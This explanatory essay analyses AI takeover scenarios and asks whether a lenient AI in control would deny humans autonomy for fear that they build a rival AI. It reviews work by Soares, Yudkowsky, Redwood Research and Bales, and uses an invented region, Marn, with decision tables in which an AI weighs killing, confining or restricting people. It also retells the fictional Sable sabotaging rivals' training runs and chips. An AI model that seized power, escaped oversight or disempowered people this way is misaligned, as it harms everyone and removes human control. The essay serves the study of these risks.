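# The risk of a rival AI as a reason not to return power to humans

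## What it would mean for an AI in control to return power

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long discussed a scenario in which AI systems take control of the world from humans. They disagree about how likely this is, whether anyone would survive it, and what the survivors could expect. Some writers think that an AI with even slight goodwill towards people would let them live. According to one argument, it would still not let them govern themselves, because a free society that had built one such AI could build another to compete with it. Most of the direct discussion of this argument is in forum posts and one book, and participants use words such as "survival" and "disempowerment" in different ways.

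### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

The AI in the scenario is usually a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including strategy and research. Published definitions vary slightly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement is a petition to prohibit such systems until scientists broadly agree that developers can build them safely and the public strongly supports it. According to the petition, many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building a superintelligence in the coming decade.

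A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales sets out the usual argument that misalignment could lead to a loss of human control. Some AI systems will choose their actions to promote a goal. Money, computing technology and energy help with almost any goal, so these systems have a reason to acquire them. AI systems may also come to outnumber and outperform people, who will by then have handed them a good deal of control, so an attempt to seize more might succeed. Bales regards the existing arguments for the strongest premises as speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

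*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. The definition excludes power that AIs obtain by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deal. The AI in control is the AI, or coalition of AIs, that holds effectively all power after a takeover.

### Why some writers expect survivors

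An AI in control that cared nothing for people would probably kill them as a side effect of other projects. Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze, even if the AI had no interest in the Earth. Redwood Research describes a similar scenario in which industrial growth boils the oceans or strips the biosphere for material. Soares adds that survivors might build a second superintelligence, which would give the AI a further reason to kill people. He says his post deals only with an AI that is completely indifferent to them.

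A lenient AI is an AI in control that gives some weight, possibly tiny, to humans surviving or living as they wish. Even a tiny weight might be enough for people to survive, since Redwood Research estimates that keeping them alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on many things they care little about, including the good treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would have no such preferences. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, suggests that an AI might get a preference for human survival from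 training on human writing. Most people would not let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were cheap and safe, and an AI trained on what people write might take a similar view of humans.

Redwood Research roughly estimates that, given a takeover, there is about an 85% chance that the AI has some small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that this motivation exists and is enough to carry people through the industrial expansion. The gap covers AIs too impatient to accept any delay, AIs racing one another, and an AI that never gets round to a very minor aim. Redwood still puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expects around half of all people to die, partly because killing people may help an AI take over. These figures come from notes that their author calls low-effort, and are best read as opinion.

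In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even if an AI spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would still affect how it did so. Human conservationists might edit the cruellest parasites out of nature if they could, and an AI that wanted to conserve humans would probably want to make changes of its own. The crux is whether a small concern would attach to living people as they are or to something that only resembles them. Yudkowsky and Soares think some kind of distortion is the normal result. Redwood Research, which counts rewiring people against their will as a form of death, thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill or remake people. It guesses that, given a takeover, such wishes add about 8% to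 the chance that a large share of people die. Both positions rest on analogy and intuition, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. The question of whether humans would govern themselves arises only if Redwood's more hopeful view is at least partly right.

### Four outcomes in one region

Writers often treat human disempowerment and extinction as one outcome. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, writes of the "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction", as though extinction were a case of disempowerment. The Future of Life Institute lists disempowerment, loss of freedom and extinction as separate concerns. That separation is more useful here because an AI might have good reason to deny people power but no reason to deny them freedom or survival.

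**Example – the region of Marn**

Marn is an imaginary region of ten million people. It has farms, a port, hydroelectric dams, two research universities, a factory that makes chips for cars, and one large data centre. An elected assembly governs it. Some years after a takeover, the assembly wants to decide whether to build a hospital, whether to restart AI research in the data centre, and whether the AI in control should take apart the planet Mercury for building material.

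| Outcome | The hospital | AI research | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left to vote | Nobody is left to vote | Nobody is left to vote |
| Survival in confinement | The AI decides | The AI forbids it | The AI decides |
| Local self-government under limits | The assembly decides | The AI forbids it | The AI decides |
| Returned power | The assembly decides | Depends on the terms | Marn's vote counts, and the AI cannot set it aside |

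Redwood Research uses "extinction" only for cases where an AI takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. If a few thousand people survived in one valley of Marn, the outcome would be a catastrophe but not extinction. People who had willingly moved their minds onto computers would also count as alive.

In confinement, the AI keeps Marn's people alive and decides how they live. Redwood Research mentions a shelter in which people survive while industry ruins the planet outside. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that keeps people apart so that they cannot kill each other, and another that puts digital copies of them in a simulated world and leaves them there. Confinement could be comfortable, and the assembly might even keep meeting, but its vote on the hospital would be only advisory.

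Under local self-government, the vote on the hospital is final. Bales describes a large-scale version in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He also says an AI might remove humans as a threat just by restricting a small number of dangerous technologies, much as governments do now. Soares, answering comments on his post, mentions far heavier limits, with humanity held for ever within the solar system at a low level of technology. He thinks this unlikely, and a commenter replied that the AI would need few resources to avoid both restrictions. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a more generous arrangement, in which people live as well as modest resources permit, with no other restriction, but receive only a sliver of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach.

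Local self-government also requires that people's decisions really are their own. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that lets humanity grow and change but steers the growth towards the AI's own odd preferences. If the AI in control did this to Marn, the assembly would look fully self-governing but have very little real control over its decisions.

Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but never regain a real say over the long-term future. The term covers both a Marn that stays in confinement and one that governs itself happily for a million years but never affects what happens to Mercury.

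An AI in control returns power when humans regain influence over the world's future that the AI cannot cancel at will. A binding veto over one planet would qualify, even though it would not make humans the AI's equals. This does not settle the matter of the data centre, since Marn might hold that veto and still be banned from AI research. The ban limits autonomy, which is people's ability to run their own affairs, including deciding which technologies to develop.

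### Power to do things and power over others

Marn could be a very good place to live even if the AI had not returned power to humans. Bales's distinction between power over people and power to do things helps describe this situation. Power over someone is, roughly, the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not do. Power to do things is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and Bales concentrates on those that make up a flourishing life, such as finding food and shelter, forming social connections and doing something meaningful.

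When one party gains illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, the other party necessarily loses. But both parties can gain power to do things. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do more, and the patients can do more as well. An AI in control could therefore greatly enlarge what Marn's people can do without giving up anything itself. They might have better medicine and more free time than any population alive today, but they would have no power over the AI, because no vote of theirs could make it do anything other than what it already intended.

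Bales treats influence over the course of civilisation separately and calls its absence disenfranchisement. His galactic example shows that people can be disenfranchised even while they run their own region well. He leaves open whether this loss counts as disempowerment, but suggests the answer depends partly on whether the civilisation the AIs build is good.

The definition of returned power therefore has two conditions, and a generous AI could meet one without the other. Suppose the AI in control asked Marn about Mercury and always did as the assembly wished. Marn would have influence, but the AI could withdraw it at any time. Bales mentions two circumstances that would bind an AI more firmly, although he does not discuss them as ways of returning power. Humans might have weapons that were safe enough from a first attack, and destructive enough, that taking the Earth would not be worth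 the retaliation. Alternatively, a group of AIs, some of which respected human flourishing, might set up institutions that limited what any member could do to people.

Some readers will think the second condition too strict, because the AI's ability to interfere may seem unimportant if it never does. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, another forum post, suggests something similar. People's decisions are their own even though the laws of physics carry them out, and the post says the same could be true if a superintelligence carried them out. A commenter objected that people would come to defer to the AI and lose the skills on which free decisions depend. The republican tradition in political philosophy holds that people who live under a master are dominated even if the master happens not to interfere. Bales cites this view through Philip Pettit but takes no side.

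The rival argument requires the condition whichever view is right. A rival is a second superintelligence, built by humans after the takeover, that could contest the first one's control or resources. An AI that can cancel Marn's freedoms at will can do so when it finds a rival under construction, if it notices in time. So the danger is greatest for freedoms that the AI cannot take back.

Even without fearing a rival, an AI might refuse to share the wider future because it wants the matter for itself. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* stresses that matter is finite, even for a superintelligence. A comfortable life for Marn would use almost none of it, but giving up a serious share of the galaxies would leave the AI with less for its own goals. Self-interest could explain why the AI ignores the vote on Mercury, but not why it bans research in one data centre. That research uses a trivial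 amount of matter, so fear of a rival has to explain the ban.

### The question to judge

Suppose the AI in control is lenient, and Marn's people are alive and able to build their hospital. Is the danger that they would build a rival enough reason for the AI to deny them autonomy over their technology and refuse to return power to them?

The argument has several premises, which need to be stated separately because different writers hold different ones. The next step is to estimate whether Marn, or a whole world of free people like Marn, could build a rival, and how long it would take. If they never could, the AI has nothing to fear from a rival and the argument fails.

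A rival AI, if one is possible, would start behind the AI in control in ability, hardware and territory, perhaps far enough behind to be harmless. If it still posed some danger, the AI in control would have options ranging from killing everyone, through confinement and policing, to accepting the risk. The option that a lenient AI would choose determines which freedoms Marn keeps, and Marn might keep many even without the freedom to do AI research. A limit that the AI needs ten years after a takeover may be unnecessary after ten thousand, so it also matters whether the AI could ever safely lift the limit and whether Marn could hold the AI to a promise to do so.

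## The argument, premise by premise

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Both men have warned that people could build a rival AI, usually giving this as one of several reasons why an AI would kill everyone. Applying the warning to a lenient AI requires extra premises that their argument did not need.

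### Soares's version from 2023

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023 for readers who thought an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to kill them. Most of his answer is about the energy the AI could take from the sun and the biosphere. He then calls the conclusion overdetermined, meaning it has more reasons than it needs, and gives the danger of a rival AI as the extra reason.

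Soares accepts that people alone might have no chance against the first AI, but he thinks the next superintelligence they built "could in principle be a problem". He argues that the AI would probably find it easier to take people apart than to make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever they came up with. In a footnote, he adds that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them everywhere, well enough to detect and shut down every attempt at a competing superintelligence, while clever people worked to defeat the monitoring.

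In a second footnote, Soares says he expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner, and that it might act even earlier to prevent them from creating other AIs. So the risk of a rival could lead an AI to kill people while they were still useful to it.

Soares says that none of this is particularly new. He believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which may explain why he thinks permanent confinement is unlikely. But in the comments he says he is not arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity, for example in a zoo run by aliens or on an asteroid turned into a computer.

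### Earlier and later versions

Other researchers had already argued that an AI might remove threats in general. In 2022, Cohen and his colleagues imagined an AI that wanted to secure control over its own reward. They suggested that it might "eliminate potential threats" and use all available energy to do so, according to Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*. Soares makes the narrower point that an AI that had already taken control might have little to fear from people's own weapons, but people could still be dangerous to it if they could build something stronger than themselves.

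Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the point in 2025 in *Can the AI be satisfied*, one of the answers on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider an AI that wants only a limited amount, such as one solar system or one galaxy. They doubt that many AIs would be like this, because an AI with many wants would never be satisfied if even one of them had no limit. But they argue that even a satisfied AI might treat people as a source of threats, especially because people could build a rival AI that competed for the resources it wanted. They say it might do so even if people clearly had no interest in competing with it. On this version of the argument, promises of good behaviour from Marn's assembly would not be enough, because the AI would be worried about what people were able to do.

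The same answer briefly considers an AI that wants to keep humanity around. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a grim result, but they refer readers to other arguments for it. One, from *If Anyone Builds It*, is that an AI would edit people to suit its other preferences, which does not depend on the danger of a rival. *Its Favorite Things*, the introduction to this group of online answers, calls it a relatively central point that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. The argument that a lenient AI would keep people alive but unfree because of rivals therefore uses one of their premises, but they do not make that argument themselves.

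*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also tells the story of Sable, an AI that worries about competitors before it has taken over. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Sable corrupts other companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chip manufacturing. It cannot reach some military laboratories because their networks are disconnected from the outside. Sable then begins to look for ways to weaken human control without losing the infrastructure it depends on. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of what a real AI would do, but it shows that an AI afraid of rivals has options besides killing. An AI in control would have more options than Sable, since it could gain access to the military laboratories.

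Yudkowsky and Soares both gave interviews in October 2025. According to a summary of Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), Yudkowsky gave three reasons an AI might cause human extinction: its industry could kill people as a side effect, it could use their atoms, or they might try to build a competing AI or use nuclear weapons. Soares also began with side effects in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Rivals remained a supplementary reason, as they had been in 2023.

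### Indifferent and lenient AIs

Even if an indifferent AI would kill us, it does not follow that a lenient AI could not free us. The danger of a rival AI may be the same in both cases, but it plays a different role in each argument.

An indifferent AI gains nothing from people being alive, so if killing them takes little effort, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a rival is reason enough to do it. Soares therefore did not need to estimate how likely a rival was or how much harm it could do. A lenient AI loses something it values when people die or lose their freedom, so it would have to weigh that loss against the danger, which requires at least a rough idea of how large the danger is.

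Soares's conclusion would hold even if a rival posed no danger, because his indifferent AI would still want the sun. A lenient AI has already given up what it could gain by killing people, so the case for it restricting their freedom rests almost entirely on its fear of a rival. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that an AI could easily take all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, without killing anyone, and that it would kill people solely out of fear of another AI in only a very narrow range of cases. Anyone who argues that a lenient AI must deny people their autonomy has to answer this objection.

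His comparison between killing and surveillance is also weaker support than it appears. If watching people is harder than killing them, an indifferent AI has a reason to kill, but this does not show that watching would fail. A lenient AI might still choose to watch people because killing them would destroy something it cares about.

None of this shows that a lenient AI would free people. Its small concern for humans might be enough to keep them alive but too weak to outweigh the risk of letting them run their own affairs.

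### The five premises

The argument about a lenient AI in control can now be stated in full:

1. People who were free to develop any technology could build a rival.
2. If they could build one, some of them would.
3. The rival could do serious damage to what the AI in control values.
4. The AI could not reduce this danger enough by any method that left people their autonomy.
5. The AI's leniency is worth less to it than the danger that would remain if people kept their autonomy.

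If all five premises are true, a lenient AI denies people autonomy. It also refuses to return power to them, because giving them power it could not revoke would make a rival AI harder to stop.

#### Premise 1: free people could build a rival

The main evidence for this premise is that people will have built an AI once already. A commenter on Soares's post notes that anyone discussing a takeover assumes humans built the first AI, which makes a second highly probable. However, the builders of the first AI had the whole world economy behind them. Survivors might have lost most of its chip factories and power stations, and much of its population. Marn has one data centre and a factory that makes chips for cars.

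Premise 1 is about what people could do if nobody interfered. It is false if a free society would lack the hardware, energy or skills to build a rival and could not recover them in any period that matters to the AI. It is not false just because the AI has taken the hardware away. Another commenter suggested that the AI could destroy all human technological infrastructure, since eight billion "cavemen" would not build a superintelligence soon, but conceded that this might be just as bad for the majority, who depend on global supply chains. Destroying infrastructure or seizing GPUs would stop a rival by restricting people, so both belong under premise 4. The next step in assessing premise 1 is to estimate how much computing, knowledge and time people would need.

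#### Premise 2: some people would build it

People who had lost the world to one superintelligence might not want to build another, and they would have to consider how the AI in control would respond. But some might see a rival AI as their only chance of winning the world back, and others might not believe it was dangerous. An AI planning for the distant future would also have to consider generations who had never lived through a takeover.

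The premise is false if building a rival would take the cooperation of most of society and most people would refuse, or if a free society could reliably enforce its own ban. The cost of a rival therefore affects whether enough people would be willing to build one, as well as whether they could. A few enthusiasts would be enough if a small group could afford it, but not if it took the resources of a continent.

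#### Premise 3: the rival could do serious damage

Soares claims only that the next superintelligence might in principle be a problem. One commenter replied that the AI in control would be much better than humanity at building superintelligences, so it should worry more about whether the successors it builds share its goals. Another answered that the AI could have both problems. The first commenter then suggested that a rival built by humans might matter if AI ability leveled off somewhat above human level, so that the first AI became superintelligent quickly but could not get far ahead of later ones.

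If ability continued to rise far beyond that point, the premise would be harder to defend. It could still be true, because a rival could harm the interests of the AI in control without defeating it. The rival might destroy valuable equipment on Earth, or send out spacecraft and claim territory that the AI wanted. The premise is false if the AI's head start is so large that it could contain any newcomer with very little effort or loss. Whether the head start is that large depends on how quickly a late rival could catch up, which needs a separate comparison.

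The argument supports its conclusion only if the same rival is possible to build, strong enough to matter and hard to catch in time. A small project in a basement might escape detection but produce nothing that could threaten the AI in control. A project that used the output of several power stations might produce something dangerous, but the AI would find it easily.

#### Premise 4: nothing short of removing autonomy is enough

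Soares argues that making the AI's infrastructure robust or monitoring everyone would be harder than killing people, but premise 4 requires the stronger claim that these alternatives would leave too much danger. The premise is false if the AI could protect itself well enough while leaving people's choices alone, or if it could detect a forbidden project in time without controlling the rest of people's lives. A commenter on Soares's post argued that assigning several superintelligent police to each person would take the AI few resources compared with keeping that person alive. Comparing the resources needed to kill, confine, police or tolerate people would test this claim.

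Autonomy comes in degrees, so the premise also needs to be more exact. Suppose the AI could remove nearly all of the danger by closing Marn's data centre and inspecting its chip factory. Marn would lose some autonomy, but the assembly could still decide on the hospital and most other matters. If the AI also had to control every school, workshop and private conversation, very little self-government would remain. Showing that the AI must forbid AI research does not show that it must confine people. How much freedom is at stake depends on which activities could lead to a rival and how closely the AI would have to watch them.

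#### Premise 5: leniency is worth less than the danger

This premise compares how much the AI cares about people's freedom with how much danger remains, and nobody has measured either. It is false if the AI cares enough or the danger is small enough. Paul Christiano thinks the sacrifice involved is so small that even slight preferences would decide the matter.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to paint one car red. It could still spend more and more energy checking that the car was red and building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. An AI like this might never treat residual risk, the chance that a rival appears despite its precautions, as too small to bother with, which can seem to support the premise. But a lenient AI also has a preference about how people live, and it may want to satisfy that preference further too.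 Even if an AI always wants a little more safety, we can't infer from this what it would give up to get it.

The AI might also not trade its leniency against other goals. A commenter on Soares's post expects AIs trained on human culture to come to respect the boundaries of existing beings, including humans. If an AI treated this respect as a rule, it might refuse to confine people even when doing so would better serve its other goals. Premise 5 would not describe such an AI, although its rule might still permit a ban on building rivals.

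### One argument, several outcomes

People who accept all five premises can still disagree about what the AI would do, because that depends on how much danger each method of prevention leaves and how strongly the AI cares.

**Example – four ways to treat Marn**

The AI in control gives each way of treating Marn's people a score, S = V − pL. V is the value the AI places on people living that way, p is the chance that they build a rival, and L is the damage the rival would do, here 1,000 units. The example leaves out the cost of guards and monitoring.

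| Option | Value to the AI (V) | Chance of a rival (p) | Expected damage (pL) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confine them | 1 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Allow self-government but ban AI research | 4 | 0.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Allow full autonomy | 5 | 5% | 50 | −45 |

With these numbers, the AI bans AI research and leaves the other decisions to the assembly. It values full autonomy most, but full autonomy is far too dangerous.

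Suppose the ban is easier to evade, so that the chance of a rival under self-government is 2% instead of 0.1%. The expected damage rises to 20 and the score for self-government falls to −16. Confinement is then the best option. The only change is to premise 4, the claim about what prevention can achieve. The AI cares about people as much as before, and the rival is no more dangerous.

The strength of the AI's leniency, the subject of premise 5, can be varied in the same way, by multiplying every figure in the table's value column by a number k and leaving the chances unchanged. When k is below 0.1, confinement scores less than zero and the AI kills everyone, even though it places some value on their lives. When k is between 0.1 and 0.3, it confines them. Between 0.3 and 49 it allows self-government with a ban on AI research, and it allows full autonomy only above 49.

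The exact thresholds depend on invented numbers, but the direction of leniency's effect does not. As long as an AI scores its options in this way, stronger leniency can only move it towards options that it values more for people's sake, while weaker leniency can lead it to choose human extinction. The claim that a lenient AI would let people live but never let them govern themselves is true only for a limited range of leniency, from 0.1 to 0.3 in the example. A defender of that claim has to explain why a real AI's concern for people would be in that range.

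In the example, the argument also depends on the rival being as dangerous as premise 3 assumes. If the damage is 10 units instead of 1,000, full autonomy scores 4.5 and a ban on research scores 3.99. The AI then has no reason to restrict Marn, even though people are just as likely to build a rival.

Returning power would need another row in the table. Marn's people might have the same everyday freedoms as under the ban, and a veto over Mercury that the AI could not cancel. A lenient AI might value that arrangement more than the ban alone. But if the people used their veto to protect a hidden laboratory or block inspections, the chance of a rival would be higher than under the ban. Whether the AI agreed would depend on the terms of the veto.

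The scores also describe a single decision, but the AI could change its policy as its head start grew. Each of the five premises could therefore be true at one time and false at another.

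## Estimating whether a free human society could build a rival

Nobody knows what it takes to build a superintelligence, so any estimate of whether free people could build a rival has to start from frontier models, the most capable AI systems companies build now. Building one requires advanced chips, electricity, data, algorithms and skilled people. Survivors of a takeover might have plenty of some of these and almost none of others.

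### Chips and electricity

To train a model, a developer runs it on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers call the amount of calculation this takes "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, which the research organisation Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited the Grok 4 figure in September 2025 and noted that companies often keep their real figures secret. Some company has probably trained a larger model since.

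The data centres that do this work use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 MW. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI estimates the sites' power from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top two is uncertain. It also finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

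Survivors could repeat the Grok 4 run with much less than this. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that analysts use as a benchmark for AI chips, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need about 8,000 years for the run. Chips rarely reach their top speed in training. If they ran at a third of it, the run would take 24,000 chips one year. At a little over a kilowatt per chip, they would draw about 30 MW, which a modest hydroelectric dam can supply.

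Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s were sold worldwide through 2025. If a takeover destroyed 99.8% of them, the remaining 40,000 could still repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven months, provided people could gather and connect them in one place. A society left alone with even a small fraction of today's chips would therefore not need a chip industry for its first attempt at building a rival.

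It would need one later, because chips wear out. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), although it began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025. An AI in control could stop nearly all production by closing a handful of factories, and a war might close them by accident. The industry took 75 years to get from the first transistor in 1947 to the H100 in 2022. People with textbooks and some surviving engineers would presumably be faster, but nobody has ever had to rebuild such an industry, so there is no record of how long it takes. Marn's factory for car chips would give it a start, but those chips are slower and less efficient than AI chips, so Marn would need far more of them and far more electricity.

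### Models, data and know-how

A trained model is a file that people can easily copy, and many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In 2024, Epoch AI counted 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and almost half of them had downloadable weights. Copies of such models are stored on private machines all over the world, which makes them very hard to erase.

The downloadable models are also close to the best. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It had earlier put the lag at three months. These averages may understate the lag, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests without making it equally good at real work.

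If the lag stayed the same until a takeover, survivors would have models about as good as the leading ones had been four months earlier. Those models could still be far from superintelligent, because if AI was improving quickly enough to make a takeover possible, the last four months might account for most of the difference between an ordinary model and the AI in control.

Know-how is harder to preserve than weights. The basic methods have been published so widely that no takeover could plausibly remove them, but the companies with the strongest models now publish less. Stanford HAI (2026), which produces the AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, the size of the data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive systems. After a takeover, the people who knew these details might be dead or unable to find each other.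 Open models trail the leading ones by only a short time, which suggests that other researchers can work out much of this themselves, although they have done so with large supplies of chips and sometimes by training on the leading models' answers.

Data falls somewhere between the two. Many copies of text archives exist, but frontier companies no longer depend on raw text. An essay from Epoch AI describes a shift to heavily filtered and artificial data, aimed at the tasks a model should do well, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data. Survivors could not buy that much expert labour, but they could make up for part of the loss by using an open-weight model to write training data for the next one.

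Some people at Marn's two research universities would probably understand all this. Whether there were enough of them would depend partly on how much of the work they could hand to AI.

### Research without AI assistants

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure is the company's own, and it does not show that people could not do the work Claude leads.

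The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from the non-profit spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data. They found that the test scores of its models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the researchers tentatively attribute about 80% of the present speed-up to AI assistance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that without AI tools Anthropic would improve its models nearly 40% more slowly than it does now, but still at about 1.2 times its old pace.

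Anthropic's employees think AI makes a much larger difference. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and speeding up each person's tasks does not speed up a whole project by the same amount. METR's measurement has weaknesses too. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about that, survivors would lack some of the most useful know-how.

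A society without AI tools would therefore be slower, but this evidence suggests that losing the tools would matter less than losing chips. Anyone with a downloaded model and enough chips to run it would still have a research assistant unless the AI in control took away one or the other. The loss could be greater if the takeover happened several years from now and researchers had by then handed over so much of their work to AI that few could still do it alone.

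### How long a shortage of compute would last

The most obvious way to keep people from building a rival is to leave them too little compute. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so a limit that works now may fail later.

**Example – a compute limit for Marn**

Marn's data centre holds 20,000 chips, each as fast as an H100. Suppose that training a rival takes 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4. The chips would take about two and a half years to do this at a third of their top speed.

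Now suppose that the AI in control caps each training run at 10²³ FLOP, much as some proposed treaties would cap them. That is about what 58 of Marn's chips can do in a month. Call the requirement C and the limit A, so that C/A is 10,000. If better methods divide the requirement by a factor g every year, then after t years a rival takes C/gᵗ. The limit fails when this has fallen to A, which gives:

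t = ln(C/A) / ln(g)

| Yearly fall in the requirement (g) | Years the limit holds | Years added by a limit ten times stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The formula also applies to a society short of compute because a war destroyed its chips. A is then the most compute the society can gather for one run.

A stricter limit delays a rival only a little. At g = 6, cutting Marn's allowance from 58 chips for a month to about six would add 1.3 years. For the limit to hold for a century at that rate, C/A would have to be a 78-digit number. A fixed limit can work for long only if progress slows down or stops.

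The growth rates in the table come from attempts to measure past progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. It then estimates how much ability additional compute adds by comparing models within three families of Meta's LLaMA, whose members share a training method but differ in compute. It attributes the remaining improvement among frontier models to better methods. By this estimate, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen about sixfold a year, though the results from the three families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year.

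The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, Soares's organisation, used a simpler method. For each level of ability, it drew a line through the models that had each reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a median factor of 16 a year, or 60 when the author weights the levels by judgement. The author expects a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The post also gives the older figure of 3, which Ho and other colleagues calculated in 2024 from data for 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's essay reviews all of these estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At 10, Marn's limit would hold for exactly four years.

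Marn would probably not achieve these rates. They come from a very large industry whose compute was growing fivefold a year, and some of the measured progress seems to depend on that growth. The essay describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. For the same result, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A society that cannot train larger models would therefore benefit less from a method like this. Allowing for this effect, the experimenters estimated a yearly improvement of 2.23 times, which would make Marn's limit last 11.5 years. That estimate is a weak basis for a forecast, because their largest experiment used about 100,000 times less compute than the scale for which they gave it.

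New methods may also need a lot of compute to discover. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. They found that the largest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and check, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from small versions. If so, a limit on compute would also slow research into ways around the limit.

The published industry rates also describe how quickly a level of ability becomes cheaper after somebody has reached it. In Marn's case, only the AI in control has reached superintelligence, and it has no reason to share its methods. Marn's researchers would have to discover their own, which is slower than catching up.

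Two arguments point the other way. The first is about distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Survivors could use distillation to make a version of their best downloaded model that needs much less compute, but not to surpass that model. For that they would need a stronger teacher, and the only one available would be the AI in control. If it talked freely with people, somebody might in principle collect enough of its answers to train a model on them.

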